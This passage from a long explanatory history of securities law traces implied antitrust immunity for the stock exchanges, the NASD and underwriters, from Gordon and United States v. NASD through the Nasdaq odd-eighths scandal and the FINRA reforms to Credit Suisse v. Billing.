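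Congress had followed all this closely. Committees in both houses concluded that fixed rates should end, but they left that to the SEC as long as it made progress. The amendments that became law on June 4, 1975, banned fixed commissions but allowed the SEC to bring them back if it made certain findings. Blackmun concluded from this that Congress still wanted the SEC to decide whether commissions could be fixed.

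### Plain repugnancy

Immunity still required a direct conflict between antitrust law and the Securities Exchange Act, which the U.S. Supreme Court called a "plain repugnancy". Blackmun found one because antitrust law would prohibit fixed commissions outright, while the Act let the SEC decide whether and on what terms to allow them. Enforcing the prohibition would take that decision away from the agency. The standards also differed, since antitrust law protects only competition, while the SEC also had to consider the economic health of investors, the exchanges and the securities industry.

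Blackmun's further claim that the exchanges might be unable to obey both a court and the SEC is less convincing. The SEC had allowed fixed rates but had never ordered the exchanges to keep them, so an exchange could have complied with both laws by letting its members compete. In a footnote, Blackmun noted the Justice Department's concession that an exchange would not be liable if the SEC had ordered it to fix rates, and he saw no significant difference between such an order and the SEC's long scrutiny and approval. His argument is stronger as one about who has the authority to decide, because a court that forbids a practice the agency may permit has overruled the agency, even if the exchange could easily obey the court.

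*Gordon* also changed what an exchange had to prove. *Silver* had made necessity the test, and the Justice Department wanted a trial on whether the exchanges needed fixed rates. Blackmun called that a separate, factual question about the wisdom of the practice, which would matter only if there was no immunity. The legal question was whether an antitrust suit would conflict with the SEC's supervision. The exchanges could therefore win without showing that fixed commissions benefited investors. That helped them, because fixed rates had ended eight weeks before the decision, and Blackmun noted "no reports of disastrous effects".

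Blackmun did not extend the same protection to everything related to commissions. In *Thill Securities v. New York Stock Exchange* (1970), an appeals court had refused to dismiss a challenge to an exchange rule against sharing commissions with nonmembers. He distinguished that case because its record contained no evidence of how far the SEC had reviewed the rule, the statute did not specifically list the subject, and an exchange might apply the rule in a discriminatory way.

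Investors who lost their antitrust claim could still ask a court to review the SEC's actions, but the SEC had once tried to avoid such review. In litigation over the 1971 rates, it argued that it had only failed to object to them, not approved them, so a court had nothing to review. A Senate subcommittee complained about this argument, a federal appeals court rejected it, and the SEC appeared to have dropped it by the time of *Gordon*. If the argument had succeeded, an exchange could have claimed immunity based on supervision that no court could examine.

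### How much supervision is enough

Two justices who joined Blackmun's opinion wrote separately to limit it. William O. Douglas, a former SEC chairman, wrote that the "mere existence" of a power to review rates could not justify immunity. He reasoned that antitrust law protects the public's interest in competition, so courts should set it aside only when an equivalent protection is actually working in its place. He wanted the SEC to be "actively and aggressively" using its powers, and he was satisfied that it had done so with commissions.

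Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed that an agency's "reserve power of oversight" does not necessarily immunize the rules an exchange adopts. But he based immunity on what Congress did in 1934. Congress knew that the exchanges had always fixed commissions, chose not to prohibit the practice, and gave the SEC direct authority over it. Stewart took this as a decision that fixed rates would serve the Act's policies until the SEC ruled otherwise. His reasoning would have made commissions immune even during the years when the SEC paid them little attention, while Douglas's might not have. Blackmun relied on the statute, the SEC's record and Congress's later approval together, and did not say whether immunity required all three.

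### Mutual fund shares and the NASD

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the point the same day in *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers, Inc.* (1975), which it decided by five votes to four. The case concerned the resale of mutual fund shares. A fund ordinarily sells its shares to a principal underwriter, which supplies dealers, who sell to the public. The price usually includes a sales charge called a load. Investors can redeem their shares from the fund for approximately the value of the underlying assets.

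Suppose a share is worth $10 and the load is 80 cents. A new investor pays $10.80, and a departing one receives $10. If a broker could match the two at $10.40, each would be 40 cents better off before the broker's fee, and the official dealers would lose a sale. Trading outside the fund's own distribution chain is called a secondary market.

An active secondary market in mutual fund shares existed before 1940, and some of the trading was abusive. Most funds based each day's share price on the previous day's closing stock prices, so for several hours a trader could know both the current price and the next day's. Insiders who did not have to pay the load could buy at the lower price and redeem at the higher one, at the other shareholders' expense. The SEC calculated that this pricing system once cost one fund's shareholders about $133,000 in a day. "Bootleg" dealers with no contract with the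 fund also undercut its official price. Congress dealt with these problems in the Investment Company Act of 1940.

The Justice Department claimed the industry had gone further than the Act allowed. It sued the NASD, three funds, their underwriters and nine brokerage firms, and about fifty private suits followed. Seven of the government's eight counts attacked contracts between funds, underwriters and dealers. Some made dealers charge the full public price even when they only brokered a sale between two investors, and some barred dealers from trading with one another. The remaining count accused the NASD and its members of conspiring to prevent a secondary market from growing.

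Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, first rejected the defendants' argument that Section 22(d) of the 1940 Act, which required a "dealer" to sell at the public price, also covered a firm acting as a broker. The Act defined the two terms separately, and the SEC had said since 1941 that brokered sales were exempt. Powell declined to extend the section to brokered sales, partly because doing so would displace antitrust law by implication.

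Powell then upheld the contracts under section 22(f), which let funds restrict the transfer of their shares if they disclosed the restrictions and broke no SEC rule. The SEC had never issued a rule on the subject, and the Justice Department argued that an unused power could not create a conflict with antitrust law. Powell replied that Congress had deliberately let the funds act first, subject to the SEC's disapproval. In his view, more than thirty years without a rule reflected "an informed administrative judgment" that the restrictions were appropriate. Treating them as illegal per se would take away the SEC's authority to permit them.

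On the conspiracy count, no section of the Act required or authorized what the NASD had allegedly done, so Powell based immunity on the SEC's pervasive supervision of the association instead. The SEC could disapprove the NASD's rule changes, demand changes of its own, and impose them if the NASD refused. The Justice Department had tried to avoid this problem by attacking only the NASD's unofficial interpretations and its members' related conduct. Powell saw "no meaningful distinction" between the association's rules and the way it interpreted and carried them out, since the SEC oversaw both. An antitrust suit would expose the defendants to duplicate and possibly inconsistent standards.

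Powell stressed that the alleged conspiracy was meant to encourage the same kinds of restriction that section 22(f) allowed, and he described earlier grants of immunity as confined to "particular and discrete instances". He did not hold that a supervised SRO is immune in everything it does. Even so, he went further than the SEC had asked, because its brief defended the contracts but took no position on the conspiracy claim.

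### White's dissent

White, joined by Douglas, Brennan and Marshall, thought the majority had recited the presumption against immunity and then ignored it. He cited cases in which the Court had allowed antitrust challenges to transactions that an agency had approved. In 1959, for example, the Court let a suit proceed over an exchange of television stations that the Federal Communications Commission had found to be in the public interest. White would have implied immunity only where Congress had clearly replaced antitrust law with a different competitive standard, spelled out in the statute and enforced by an agency.

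Fixed commissions passed White's test because a statute that allows "reasonable" fixed prices sets a different standard from one that prohibits all price-fixing. The fund contracts failed because Section 22(f) did not mention price-fixing or boycotts and did not require the SEC to consider competition. White also found no sign that the SEC had considered how these restrictions affected competition, and it had never formally approved them. The majority called immunity essential to the statutory scheme, but White noted that the SEC, which administered the scheme, had recently asked the NASD to prohibit some of the same agreements.

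White had the better argument about the SEC's silence. An agency may leave a practice alone because it approves or because it has never looked closely, and thirty years without a rule fits either explanation. Powell could point to SEC reports that acknowledged the private agreements, but these are much weaker evidence than the studies and negotiations in *Gordon*. His position is stronger if section 22(f) gave the funds permission in advance, because the SEC then had no need to act. Stewart had just warned against relying on reserve powers, and Brennan had joined that warning, but Stewart joined Powell's opinion while Brennan dissented.

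### After fixed commissions ended

The brokerage industry had fought the end of fixed commissions. James Needham, the New York Stock Exchange's chairman, warned in 1973 that the kind of competition then under discussion would "freeze the public out of the securities markets", according to the SEC Historical Society. But fixed commissions had not stopped individual investors from leaving. Zweig's *How May Day Remade Wall Street* reports that the number of individual owners of stocks and mutual funds fell from 30.8 million in 1970 to 25.3 million in 1975.

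*The Effect of the Absence of Fixed Rates of Commissions* (1975), an SEC report to Congress, contains the first figures. It covers the period through August and draws on a survey of seventy New York Stock Exchange member firms.

| Average commission | April 1975 | August 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions, share of trade value | 0.84% | 0.62% | −26% |
| Institutions, per share | 26 cents | 21 cents | −19% |
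| Individuals, share of trade value | 1.73% | 1.69% | −2.3% |
| Individuals, per share | 30 cents | 29.5 cents | −2% |

The SEC estimated that customers of all the exchange's member firms paid $89.6 million less in the first four months than they would have under the old rates. Institutions got most of the benefit, and people who owned shares through mutual funds or pension funds would have shared in it. Gordon had sued for small investors, but individuals who bought fewer than 200 shares at a time initially paid slightly more per share than before.

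Firms that served mainly institutions lost 24 percent of their commission revenue and 46 percent of their net income between the first four months of the year and the next four. The industry as a whole remained profitable, though its pretax income fell 23 percent over the same period as expenses rose and revenue held steady. The SEC saw no grounds for a return to fixed rates, but it cautioned that trading had been heavy and share prices generally rising, so competitive rates had not yet been tested in a bad market.

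These results suggest that, at least by the 1970s, the exchanges did not need fixed commissions to function, but under *Gordon* that did not matter. The SEC's decision to abandon the rule helped the exchanges in court because it was the clearest proof that the agency had been supervising them. Investors got lower rates from then on, but they could not recover what they had overpaid during the seventeen years between the start of the SEC's first study and its decision.

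This result is defensible. If an exchange became liable for past commissions as soon as the SEC changed its policy, it would owe damages for doing what the agency had allowed, and it would have a strong reason to resist reform. But immunity also removed the threat of damages, which might have led the exchanges and the SEC to act sooner. Douglas's demand for active supervision would have reduced the risk of delay, but the majority in *NASD* did not insist on it.

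Powell wrote that the NASD's immunity applied "with equal force" now that the SEC had decided to introduce some competition into the secondary market. He did not have to decide whether immunity would still apply if firms continued a restraint after the SEC prohibited it. The Court took up that question in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), where it used *Silver*, *Gordon* and *NASD* to derive a four-part test for immunity.

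## The 1975 securities law and its failure in the Nasdaq quotation scandal

The *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975*, which wrote the ban on fixed commissions into law that June, also rewrote the law of self-regulation. One stated purpose was "to make uniform" the SEC's authority over SROs. Congress now let the SEC review exchanges' sanctions as well as the NASD's, which closed the gap that *Silver* had exposed, and gave it new powers over the SROs themselves. In 1994, two finance professors published evidence that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market the NASD owned and policed, were following a pricing custom that cost investors money. The NASD had known about the custom since 1990 but had not investigated it.

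### What Congress changed

Section 6 of the Securities Exchange Act governs exchanges, section 15A governs dealers' associations such as the NASD, and section 19 sets out the SEC's powers over both. An SRO that disciplines a member must bring specific charges, notify the member, hear the defense and keep a record. If it imposes a penalty, it must state what the member did, which rule the member broke and why the penalty is justified. An SRO must also give an outsider notice of the specific grounds and a chance to be heard before it denies membership or limits access to services that the SRO or its members offer, such as Silver's private wires.

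The Act also settled whether an SRO may cut someone off before a hearing, which Goldberg had left open in *Silver*. It may do so to some people, such as a member whose financial difficulty puts its customers at risk, but it must offer a prompt hearing afterward.

Anyone an SRO punishes or turns away can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court of appeals. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty, as it already could for the NASD, and it can order an SRO to restore a service. A dealer in Silver's position could therefore get his wires back today without an antitrust suit, but the SEC could not award him damages for the business he lost in the meantime.

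Congress also added protections for competition. Section 6(b)(8), as printed in the US Code (1994) and still in force, bars exchange rules that impose "any burden on competition not necessary or appropriate" to the Act's purposes. Section 15A has the same ban for dealers' associations, and the SEC applies the same test when it reviews a sanction. These provisions come close to the separate competitive standard that Justice White demanded in his *NASD* dissent. Because they make competition one aim among several, the SEC can allow a restraint that antitrust law would forbid. But Congress added no general antitrust exemption, so the courts still had to decide which conduct was immune.

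The SEC also gained more power over an SRO's own conduct. Section 19 lets the agency add to, delete from or abolish an SRO's rules. It also requires an SRO to enforce the securities laws and its own rules against its members, and lets the SEC punish an SRO that fails to do so without a reasonable excuse. Before 1975, according to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD, the agency could generally respond to a negligent SRO only by making a rule or ending its registration, and it rarely acted. The report lists four later cases: the Philadelphia and Boston exchanges in 1980, the Chicago Board Options Exchange in 1989, and a Chicago clearing company that paid a $2 million penalty in 1992.

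### How a rule reaches the SEC

An SRO must file a proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it, invites comments and approves it if it is consistent with the Act. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has had 45 days from publication, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve the change, reject it or open a longer proceeding. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the law treats the change as approved. Some changes, including many fees, take effect on filing, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An SRO claiming immunity for a rule approved by default would presumably have a weaker case than the exchanges had in *Gordon*, where the SEC had scrutinized the practice for years.

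One filing from the 1990s shows how the process can restrain an SRO. On Nasdaq, competing dealers called market makers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each stock. The Small Order Execution System (SOES) filled small customer orders automatically at those prices. Market makers disliked SOES because firms that used it actively could trade at a market maker's old price before it was updated. On March 28, 1994, the NASD filed a proposal to replace SOES with N\*PROVE, which would have given a market maker 15 seconds to decline each order.

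The SEC published the proposal for comment in June. It said it was concerned that customers' orders would have too little chance to meet without a dealer in between, and that dealers could more easily avoid honoring their posted prices. The NASD had withdrawn the proposal by late January 1995, so the SEC never had to rule on it. The SEC had been more accommodating about an earlier request, temporarily approving rules that limited access to SOES from January 1994.

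The SEC can also approve requests very quickly. On April 10, 1996, the NASD asked to divide its powers between two new subsidiaries, one to regulate dealers and one to run Nasdaq. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) is dated the next day, so public comment could affect only what happened after the temporary approval.

### How a sanction reaches a federal court

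The case of John Saad, a securities supervisor in Atlanta, went through every stage of review. FINRA charged him with claiming expenses from his employer for a business trip he had not taken. A FINRA hearing panel permanently barred him from working for any member firm. FINRA's internal appeals body, the National Adjudicatory Council, upheld the bar, and the SEC upheld it in 2010.

Saad then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which returned the case to the SEC in 2013 because it found that the agency had ignored facts that might have counted in his favor, including that his employer had fired him before FINRA discovered the false claims. The court returned the case again in 2017 so that the SEC could consider a new Supreme Court decision on what counts as a penalty. It upheld the bar in 2020, fourteen years after the trip.

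Saad had far more protection than Silver, since he knew the charge, answered it and obtained two court orders that made the SEC reconsider. But he was out of the industry for most of that time, and the expense of so many appeals would deter many people. This kind of review is also available only when an SRO has punished or excluded someone, so there is nothing to appeal if an SRO decides to leave its members alone.

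### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted most stocks in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Each dealer posted a bid, the price at which it would buy, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The inside spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask from all the dealers in a stock. Small investors usually bought at the lowest ask and sold at the highest bid, so the inside spread was a large part of their trading costs. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 if the spread was 25 cents and $125 if it was 12.5 cents.

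In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined quotations for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. If dealers competed freely, prices ending in one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths and seven-eighths should have been common. They were almost entirely absent in 70 of the stocks, including Apple. Without them, dealers could quote only in quarters, halves and whole dollars, so the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents. Christie and Schultz found that trading volume and other known influences on spreads could not explain the pattern, and they raised the possibility of tacit collusion.

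Later investigations found the custom that produced these numbers. In *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al.* (1996), the Justice Department described a "quoting convention" at least three decades old. A dealer whose own bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart was supposed to move its prices only in quarters. Suppose the best bid in a stock was $20 and the best ask was $20.25. A dealer eager to buy might have bid $20.125, halving the inside spread. Under the convention, its next step up was $20.25, already the asking price, so it had good reason to leave its bid at $20.

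A dealer could use odd eighths if it first narrowed its own spread, but this exposed it to more unwanted trades. In a taped conversation, a trader's assistant conceded that offering stock at seven-eighths would sometimes be useful, and another replied that "you'd give that wish up in a second to keep the spread". Each dealer gave up some trades by following the convention, and in return all of them earned wider spreads.

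Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting prices in odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, as Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*. Apple followed on the next trading day. The Justice Department tracked 224 of the most heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over a longer period.

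| 224 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks | Before publicity | March 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks that avoided odd eighths at least 99% of the time | nearly 70% | about 15% |
| Stocks whose dealers broke the convention at least 1% of the time | 5% | 45% |
| Average inside spread | 44 cents | 32 cents |

Publicity may not have been the only reason spreads narrowed. On May 24, two days before the first reports, the NASD and two trade associations had met with more than a hundred market makers at the investment bank Bear Stearns, where an NASD executive urged them to narrow their spreads. But if dealers could halve the spread in Microsoft within days of a meeting and a newspaper story, their costs had not required the wider spread.

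### Whether the dealers had an agreement

Firms that merely charge similar prices do not break section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the market makers had ever met and agreed on the convention. It argued that the convention had over time become a shared commitment that dealers enforced against one another.

The evidence of enforcement is the strongest part of that case. The department listened to about 4,500 hours of recorded telephone calls. In one, a trader complained to another firm that its employee was "trading it in eighths and he's embarrassing your firm". Traders testified that they had learned as beginners to regard such quotes as unprofessional. In 1989 the newsletter of the Security Traders Association of New York misquoted a speaker as calling the practice ethical, and the association printed a correction with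 "UNETHICAL" in capitals. Some dealers also refused to trade with firms that narrowed the spread, even when those firms offered the best price. These refusals amounted to a boycott in support of a price custom, which no statute or SEC rule authorized.

The dealers' behavior on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see, is also hard to explain without the convention. According to the SEC, about 85 percent of the prices market makers posted there between April and June 1994 were better than the best prices on Nasdaq. They used odd and even eighths almost equally there in stocks they quoted only in even eighths on Nasdaq. A better price on Instinet did not change the price at which they filled small investors' orders.

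Some economists thought the pattern had innocent causes. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed it to the characteristics of each stock and to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whether or not that dealer is quoting the best price. Others pointed to the convenience of round numbers, or doubted that hundreds of competing firms could sustain a conspiracy. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, tested the competing explanations on stocks that moved from Nasdaq to an exchange. Spreads fell sharply for the stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths and only slightly for the others. Barclay disclosed that he was a consultant to investors suing the dealers, so his result calls for some caution. It is consistent with a later study by Christie and Schultz (1999), *The initiation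 and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, which found that dealers often started or stopped using odd eighths in a stock within a single day, and that spreads changed dramatically when they did.

Preference trading can help explain why dealers had little to gain from posting better prices, but not why they telephoned competitors who did. Traders' own testimony makes it very hard to doubt that the convention existed. How much it cost investors is less certain, partly because dealers argued that lower commissions offset the wider spreads.

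### What the NASD knew

In August 1989 the New York Stock Exchange, a rival SRO, wrote to a company listed on Nasdaq, pointed out that spreads were narrower on the exchange and invited it to move. The NASD's Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, discussed the letter on June 27, 1990. According to the SEC, one member described the convention as an "ethic", and two others warned that anyone who broke the spread would get telephone calls about it. The committee decided that this was an "internal" matter for the traders' association in New York, which had printed the correction, and the NASD did not investigate.

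Two years later the NASD assigned a senior executive to study the problem. In a memorandum dated June 30, 1992, he reported that the average spread had risen 63 percent since early 1989, from 22.6 to 36.9 cents. He noted the missing odd eighths and the "peer pressure" on dealers who narrowed their spreads, and he recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The NASD's executive management received the memorandum and again opened no investigation. In August 1993 *Forbes* magazine reported the telephone calls, and the same executive wrote to his colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

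When Christie and Schultz's findings became public, the NASD denied them and commissioned research to discredit them. It had sometimes guarded against unfavorable research results before. One agreement with an outside economist let the NASD block publication for $1,000. According to an internal memorandum, the NASD wanted this term because of the bad publicity "that may be generated by poor results".

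The NASD failed even though it had the information that is supposed to be the great advantage of self-regulation. Its committees included traders who knew the custom from experience. But the market makers profited from wide spreads and held a majority on the committees that ran Nasdaq. The SEC wrote that by leaving the matter to the industry, the NASD had entrusted it to "the persons with the least incentive to address the issues".

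The NASD policed firms that cut into its market makers' profits much more energetically. It made SOES violations an enforcement priority, published a telephone number for reporting them and sent examiners on special sweeps of the firms that used the system most. Market makers supplied some of the firms' names. The New York district committee, made up largely of people from market-making firms, delayed membership applications from firms that seemed likely to trade heavily through SOES. It also required some applicants to accept restrictions that were not in the NASD's rules. The SEC took no position on whether particular SOES firms had broken the rules, and some may well have done so.

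The NASD treated market makers more leniently. Federal rules required them to honor their posted prices, but SOES firms filed several thousand complaints in 1994 that they had not. An NASD committee excluded most of these complaints using criteria inconsistent with the rules. Between 1991 and 1994, the NASD brought six formal cases over unhonored prices against the larger firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. It brought thirteen in 1995, when the SEC was investigating.

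This is stronger evidence of selective enforcement than of a general unwillingness to enforce. The NASD was ready to discipline members, and its staff had correctly identified the problem with spreads, but the NASD held back when discipline would have reduced the income of the members with the most influence over it. The record covers one market over about six years, so it cannot show how often SROs behave this way.

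The scandal also does not show that the government would have done better in the NASD's place. The SEC had the powers Congress gave it in 1975 throughout the period, and it acknowledged in its report that it shared responsibility for preventing what had happened. It did not open a formal inquiry until the fall of 1994, after the professors, the press, private plaintiffs and the Justice Department had taken up the matter. In its routine work, the SEC saw the rules that SROs proposed and the sanctions they imposed. It did not encounter the convention this way because the convention was an unwritten custom that the NASD never adopted as a rule and never punished anyone for following.

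### The reforms and FINRA

The SEC announced its settlement with the NASD on August 8, 1996. The SEC found that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and the securities laws. The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to spend an additional $100 million over five years on surveillance, examination and enforcement.

Most of the other reforms reduced the members' control over discipline. Industry committees had previously decided whether to bring a case and then judged it. Under the settlement they lost the power to block charges, and legally trained hearing officers began running the hearings, although industry members remained a majority on each panel. People from outside the industry gained a majority on the NASD's board. The NASD also promised uniform standards for admitting members and a rule prohibiting dealers from coordinating quotations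 or retaliating against a competitor.

The SEC also changed the market directly. From January 20, 1997, it phased in rules that required Nasdaq's best displayed prices to include those that market makers posted on electronic networks such as Instinet (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb 2003). A dealer could no longer offer a better price privately while the public saw only the wider spread. These rules probably did more than a promise of stricter discipline, because they weakened the incentive behind the convention.

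FINRA inherited the reformed structure in 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. By then the NASD had sold Nasdaq, which removed the conflict between owning a market and policing it. FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public members than industry members. It brings several hundred disciplinary actions a year, and a professional hearing officer leads each disciplinary panel, which usually includes two people with industry experience. Member firms, of which there were about 3,300 at the end of 2023, pay for FINRA through fees.

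### The antitrust suits and the missing defense

Investors filed the first antitrust suit in May 1994, before either federal agency had opened an investigation. The Justice Department sued twenty-four market makers on July 17, 1996, and settled with them the same day. The firms admitted no wrongdoing, but they agreed not to coordinate prices or harass competitors, and to record and review samples of their traders' telephone calls. The settlement also allowed government lawyers to arrive unannounced and listen in on calls.

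The private case went on for two more years. Sweet (1998), in *In re Nasdaq Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation*, approved settlements worth $1.027 billion from 37 firms, then described as the largest recovery in an antitrust class action. The class consisted of more than a million investors who had traded 1,659 securities between May 1989 and May 1994.

Judge Robert Sweet's two main opinions on the strength of the investors' case do not mention a claim of implied immunity. The dealers moved to dismiss on the ground that the accusations were not specific enough, and Sweet (1995), in *In re NASDAQ Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation*, granted the motion but allowed the investors to file a new complaint. In 1998 he listed the difficulties that the investors would have faced in proving liability, which included the number of firms and securities, the defense that the dealers had merely behaved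 alike, and the economists who doubted that a conspiracy was possible, but not immunity. The dealers may have raised immunity elsewhere or kept it in reserve, but both cases settled, so neither produced a judgment on the point. The episode therefore shows antitrust law operating alongside SEC supervision, but it is not a precedent against immunity.

The defense would probably have been weak under the law of the time. The SEC had never approved the quoting convention, although it had approved the fixed commissions in *Gordon*, and the Act required the NASD's rules to promote fair and informative quotations. An order against collusion would not have prevented the SEC from doing anything it wanted. The dealers could have replied that the SEC had broad authority over quotations and that, under *NASD*, close supervision could protect even conduct that no rule specifically authorized.

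The Justice Department's settlement avoided any conflict by permitting whatever conduct the securities laws, the SEC or an SRO's rules "authorized or required". Five years later, the department filed its *Brief Amicus Curiae of the United States Urging Reversal* in a Second Circuit case about stock options. It told the court that neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court had ever granted immunity for conduct that the SEC prohibited when it occurred. The Second Circuit nevertheless ruled for the options exchanges in 2003.

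If a court had accepted an implied immunity defense from the Nasdaq dealers in 1994, the investors would have lost a settlement about ten times the sum the NASD promised to spend on better enforcement. The SEC's order against the NASD provided for changes in how it would regulate, and the investors' compensation came from the antitrust suit.

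## Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007): immunity for conduct the regulator also forbids

In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court protected practices from antitrust suits even though the SEC had condemned them since 1961. The SEC had allowed the practices protected in *Gordon* and *NASD* for decades. The defendants in *Billing* were investment banks with no statutory duty to regulate anyone, and no SRO rule required the conduct the plaintiffs alleged. *NASD* had already protected some contracts between private firms, but a section of the Investment Company Act allowed those contracts, while no statute or SEC rule had ever authorized the conduct in *Billing*.

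### How banks sell new shares

A company makes an initial public offering (IPO) when it first sells shares to the public. It usually hires investment banks as underwriters, which buy the entire issue at a fixed price and resell it at a slightly higher one. The company therefore knows what it will receive, and the banks bear the loss if investors do not want the shares. Underwriters form groups called syndicates to spread that risk. Judge Richard Wesley describes an early partnership in *Billing v. Credit Suisse First Boston Ltd* (2005). In 1906, Goldman Sachs could not raise enough money by itself to finance a cigar manufacturer, so Henry Goldman persuaded Philip Lehman to share the risk.

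The members of a syndicate are competitors who agree on a price, and antitrust law might well prohibit such an agreement in another industry. Congress knew about syndicates when it wrote the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and chose to regulate them. The SEC also lets underwriters discuss demand with investors in a process called book-building. The underwriters present the company at meetings called road shows and ask investors how many shares they might buy and at what price. The company and the underwriters then settle the size and price of the offering, and the underwriters decide which investors get shares.

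That last decision can be worth a lot of money. In a "hot" offering, investors want far more shares than the company is selling, and the price jumps as soon as public trading starts. An investor who receives 1,000 shares at $20 and sells them for $50 the same day makes $30,000.

### The alleged conspiracy

Investors sued ten leading underwriters, including Credit Suisse First Boston, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, over the IPOs of several hundred technology companies between March 1997 and December 2000. The companies included Amazon, eBay and Priceline. The investors alleged that the banks had agreed to demand something extra from customers who wanted shares.

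One demand was laddering, in which a customer promised to buy more of the same shares at rising prices after trading began. A customer might receive 1,000 shares at $20 only if he promised to buy 500 more at $30 and another 500 at $40. Those orders would push up the price and attract other buyers, who would not know the demand was artificial. Under a tying arrangement, the customer also had to buy less attractive securities, such as shares in an offering that was selling badly. Banks also allegedly demanded excessive commissions on other trades. According to the complaint, they often set the extra payment as a percentage of the customer's profit on the IPO shares.

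Some plaintiffs were small investors. Michele and Bill Lucia bought 50 shares of Infonet and 25 of Buy.com from Merrill Lynch. They said Merrill had made them agree to buy more at inflated prices and to pay excessive commissions. Other plaintiffs had bought only in public trading, at prices they said the scheme had inflated. In a companion suit, investors accused several banks of giving very large allocations to investment funds that promised to hand back a third of their profits.

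The SEC had long treated these practices as manipulation. In 1961 it warned dealers not to make customers buy shares in the open market as a condition of receiving an IPO allocation. In 1984 it reported on a firm that had used such orders to quadruple a share price within hours of the start of trading. Wesley lists enforcement cases that the SEC brought against five of the ten banks between January 2002 and January 2005.

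A bank can violate the securities laws by imposing these terms on its own, but section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. In its Supreme Court brief, *Credit Suisse Sec. v. Billings* (2007), the Department of Justice therefore argued that the two bodies of law address different wrongs. The securities laws prohibit manipulation by any underwriter, while antitrust law addresses a conspiracy among underwriters to impose the same terms on every buyer in one offering after another.

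### Dismissal and reinstatement

Judge William Pauley dismissed the investors' claims in 2003. He reasoned that antitrust suits would conflict with the SEC's authority because the SEC either permitted the conduct in the complaints or had the power to regulate it. The Justice Department and the State of New York had supported the investors, and the SEC had supported the banks. But the SEC told the appeals court that, although precedent did not prevent it from authorizing some kinds of tying or laddering in the future, it was "difficult to envision" circumstances in which it would permit conduct like this.

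The Second Circuit reinstated the suits in 2005. Writing for the court, Wesley said that even a real conflict between the two laws did not establish immunity without evidence that Congress had intended to displace antitrust law. He looked for the kinds of evidence that had persuaded the Supreme Court in *Gordon* and found none. Congress had shown no sign of wanting to protect tying arrangements, and nobody claimed that the SEC could order banks to use them. An antitrust suit would not make any provision of the securities laws pointless. In every securities case where the Supreme Court or the Second Circuit had found implied immunity, the SEC had at some point authorized the practice.

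The banks also argued that the SEC supervised them as closely as it supervised the NASD. Wesley replied that an SRO has a special status because the SEC reviews, approves and can change its rules, so a court can treat the SRO's decisions as the SEC's own. Detailed rules for a private bank do not amount to SEC approval of the bank's conduct. If Wesley's view had prevailed, an SRO could have claimed immunity on a ground unavailable to the private firms it regulated.

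The Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit on June 18, 2007, by seven votes to one, with Justice Anthony Kennedy not participating. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the opinion.

### The four considerations

Breyer drew a single question from *Silver*, *Gordon* and *NASD*: whether the securities laws are "clearly incompatible" with an antitrust suit in the circumstances of the case. He treated the phrase as another way of expressing the "plain repugnancy" that *Gordon* required. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Finds That Securities Laws Preempt Antitrust Laws in IPO Litigation* (2007), a law firm's advisory, sets out the four considerations that he found critical in the earlier cases:

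1. Securities law gives a regulator authority to supervise the activities in question.
2. There is evidence that the regulator exercises that authority.
3. There is a resulting risk that the two bodies of law, if both applied, would produce "conflicting guidance, requirements, duties, privileges, or standards of conduct".
4. The conflict would affect practices "squarely within an area of financial market activity" covered by securities law.

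Breyer quickly found three of these in the banks' favor. He wrote that the SEC had legal authority to "forbid, permit, encourage, discourage, tolerate, limit" or otherwise regulate virtually everything underwriters do. The SEC had used that authority by defining in detail what underwriters may say and do at road shows, and by bringing enforcement cases. And the joint sale of new shares was central to the securities business, because well-regulated capital markets depend on it.

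The result depends partly on how broadly a court describes the conduct. As the Second Circuit noted when it applied *Billing* in *In re Short Sale Antitrust Litig.* (2009), Breyer considered the IPO process as a whole when he asked whether the conduct was central to the regulated market. The banks would have had a harder time if he had considered only laddering, since it is hard to argue that capital markets depend on it. Breyer did examine the alleged practices themselves when he assessed the risk of conflict, which took up most of his analysis.

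### Incompatible laws that forbid the same thing

The investors argued that securities law and antitrust law did not conflict because both prohibited what the banks had done. Breyer gave some weight to the possibility that the SEC would change its position, as the Court had in *Gordon*. But even assuming that the SEC would continue to forbid the conduct, he found the two laws incompatible because of the effect antitrust suits would have on conduct that the SEC allows.

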